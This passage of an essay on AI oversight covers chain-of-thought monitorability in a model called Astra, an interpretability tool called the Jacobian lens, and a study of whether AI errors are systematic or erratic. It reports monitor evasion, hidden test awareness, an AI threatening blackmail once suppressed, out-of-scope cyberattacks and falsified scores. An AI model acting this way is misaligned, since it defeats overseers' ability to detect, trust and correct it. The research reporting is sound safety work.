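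Astra may write less because it needs less written reasoning to solve problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models competition maths problems and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it solved half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. But if the increase is even roughly right, it weakens the best argument for reading chains of thought, because a model that can do all twenty steps of a plan in one pass doesn't have to write any of them down.

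AISI could still generally understand what Astra wrote. Astra's style was more compressed than Sol's and used more unclear phrases, and there was preliminary evidence that it became less legible later in long tasks. AISI also found that the reasoning summaries supplied to outside users were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. Outsiders may therefore become unable to follow a model's reasoning before its developer does.

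Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about how to write their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A chain of thought that a model can control is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests, most of which instructed it to, but apparently not on tasks it needed written reasoning to complete.

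OpenAI doesn't yet know why this control increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that the new architecture did not cause the increase. The control increased during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had likewise told critics that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, that is worse than having a risky design, because a company can abandon a design but won't want to give up a model's ability to work things out without writing.

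Some evidence is more encouraging. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned the hints that had influenced them. But monitors given everything generally did worse on Astra. Astra also seems to behave better. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its own coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

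That comparison would be misleading if the models behaved well only because they suspected a test. Astra's chain of thought showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed it, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is a sensible check, but it works only if a model that suspects a test writes that suspicion in its chain of thought.

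Developers may be able to train some monitorability back. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that increases the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. This recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models with degraded chains of thought, and it also helped models whose chains were undamaged. In principle, a private code could carry as much information about the output as plain English, so developers would still have to check that people could read the chain of thought. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model that writes little because it has little need to.

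### Reading the numbers inside

If reasoning moves from the text into the model's internal processing, people will need a way to read it there. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues thought the field still needed breakthroughs before it could supply reliable tools for overseeing AI agents, citing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by about thirty researchers.

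A year later Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a promising tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). At each layer, a model's state for a given token is a long list of numbers, h. The lens estimates which words that state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. To build it, the researchers take 1,000 samples of text and calculate how a small change in h would affect the numbers in the final layer. They average these effects into a table of numbers, J, and then calculate

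word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words roughly describe what the model is working with. Averaging over many texts separates ideas the model could talk about in general from words it is about to write.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's model Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered "8", and partway through its processing the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", so the pattern is part of the reasoning and not just a by-product of it.

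The lens can also reveal a suspicion that a model never writes down. In one artificial test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with being tested, it threatened blackmail some of the time. Suppressing patterns might disturb a model in other ways, so this doesn't prove that suspicion alone had kept it from blackmail. But it shows why OpenAI's check on Astra could miss something, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

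The patterns the lens picks out cover a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, but they seem important. When Anthropic suppressed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The long-term plans people fear would presumably need such reasoning.

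Well-practised skills don't depend on these patterns. Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. A bad habit that training had made automatic might likewise affect behaviour without appearing in the lens.

The lens also has technical limits. It identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. Someone must also interpret the words it lists. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared while the model was typing falsified scores, and the connection is easy to see afterwards. But "leverage" would be alarming in an email about an affair and ordinary in a company's accounts.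 Anthropic's examples show what the lens can find, but a safety team would also need to know how often it misses something or raises a false alarm.

Training may eventually make this evidence unreliable too. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens even without an interruption, and the model behaved better. Suppressing the new patterns mostly undid the improvement, so in this case they did contribute to the better behavior. But rewarding models for producing reassuring words in the lens would carry the same risk as rewarding reassuring chains of thought.

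None of this comes close to the complete and accurate explanation that Yampolskiy asks for, but overseers can manage with less.

### Whether errors are systematic or erratic

People can sometimes control a machine they can't read if they know how it tends to go wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong result or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error into two parts:

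error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. Suppose an operator repeatedly asks three machines for 10 paperclips:

| Paperclips made | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
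| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

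Longer chains of thought give overseers more to read and have been found easier to monitor, but a model's errors are also less consistent when its reasoning runs long. Asking a model to reason more didn't have the same effect, and it made most models' errors slightly more consistent.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small Transformers to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

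A model whose error has a larger share of variance isn't necessarily more erratic overall. If a small model has a bias² of 6 and a variance of 4, variance makes up 40% of its error. A larger model with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 2 has less of both, but variance makes up 67% of its error.

The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make control easier in some ways, because an agent that fails at random has no reason to resist being shut down. A second copy is also less likely to make the same mistake, which helps debate and other kinds of oversight by AI.

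Averaging several attempts would help too. If squared bias contributes 2 to the error and variance contributes 8, averaging eight independent attempts cuts the variance to 1 and the total error from 10 to 3. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls this way. But nobody can average eight attempts at an action that can't be undone, such as sending a payment. People would need to limit the damage any one action by an erratic agent can do.

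Systematic errors would need different protection, because every copy would go wrong in the same direction and averaging across copies would not help. Overseers who discovered the wrong goal could predict where it would lead, much as Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would win, and they could correct the goal if the system let them. Researchers designed built-in control and short horizons for this kind of error.

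The experiments don't show which kind of failure will dominate in the systems people worry about. The tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objective matched what people wanted. Where the objective doesn't match, as with Holtman's owners who rewarded smiles, they expect systematic error to dominate as models become more capable. The measure would also miss a system that behaved well until it had a chance to do otherwise, because its correct test answers would count as neither kind of error. The models tested are also old, and Astra is far more capable than any of them.

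AISI's tests of Astra suggest that real failures can be partly erratic and partly systematic. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. The failure was erratic in that most runs avoided it, but systematic in that changing the instructions nearly removed it. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to produce such attacks, Astra's chain of thought always considered the permitted scope, but Astra often went ahead anyway, so a reader could follow its reasoning and still not know what it would do next.

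### Where reading is getting easier and where it is getting harder

Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, at least at OpenAI. The best evidence is a comparison between two successive models. OpenAI expects that a few more declines of this size would soon leave it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, is more pessimistic and gives very high odds that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer be adequate for its current uses.

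Researchers are getting better at reading models' internal activity, but they could read very little at first. Nobody seems to have measured whether this progress is keeping up with the reasoning that models no longer write down. Researchers could test this by planting the same hidden aim in several generations of one company's models and recording how often a lens reveals it and how often the chain of thought does. If the lens's detection rate rose by as much as the chain of thought's fell, people would have a replacement for the chain of thought. It is just as uncertain whether errors stay erratic over weeks of work with no agreed right answer, where a wrong goal would matter most.

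It is also hard to measure how well people understand the oversight itself. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the checks they depend on. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol monitored the chains of thought. Some apparent differences between the two models came from monitoring and grading mistakes, some of which OpenAI's researchers found by reading the transcripts themselves.
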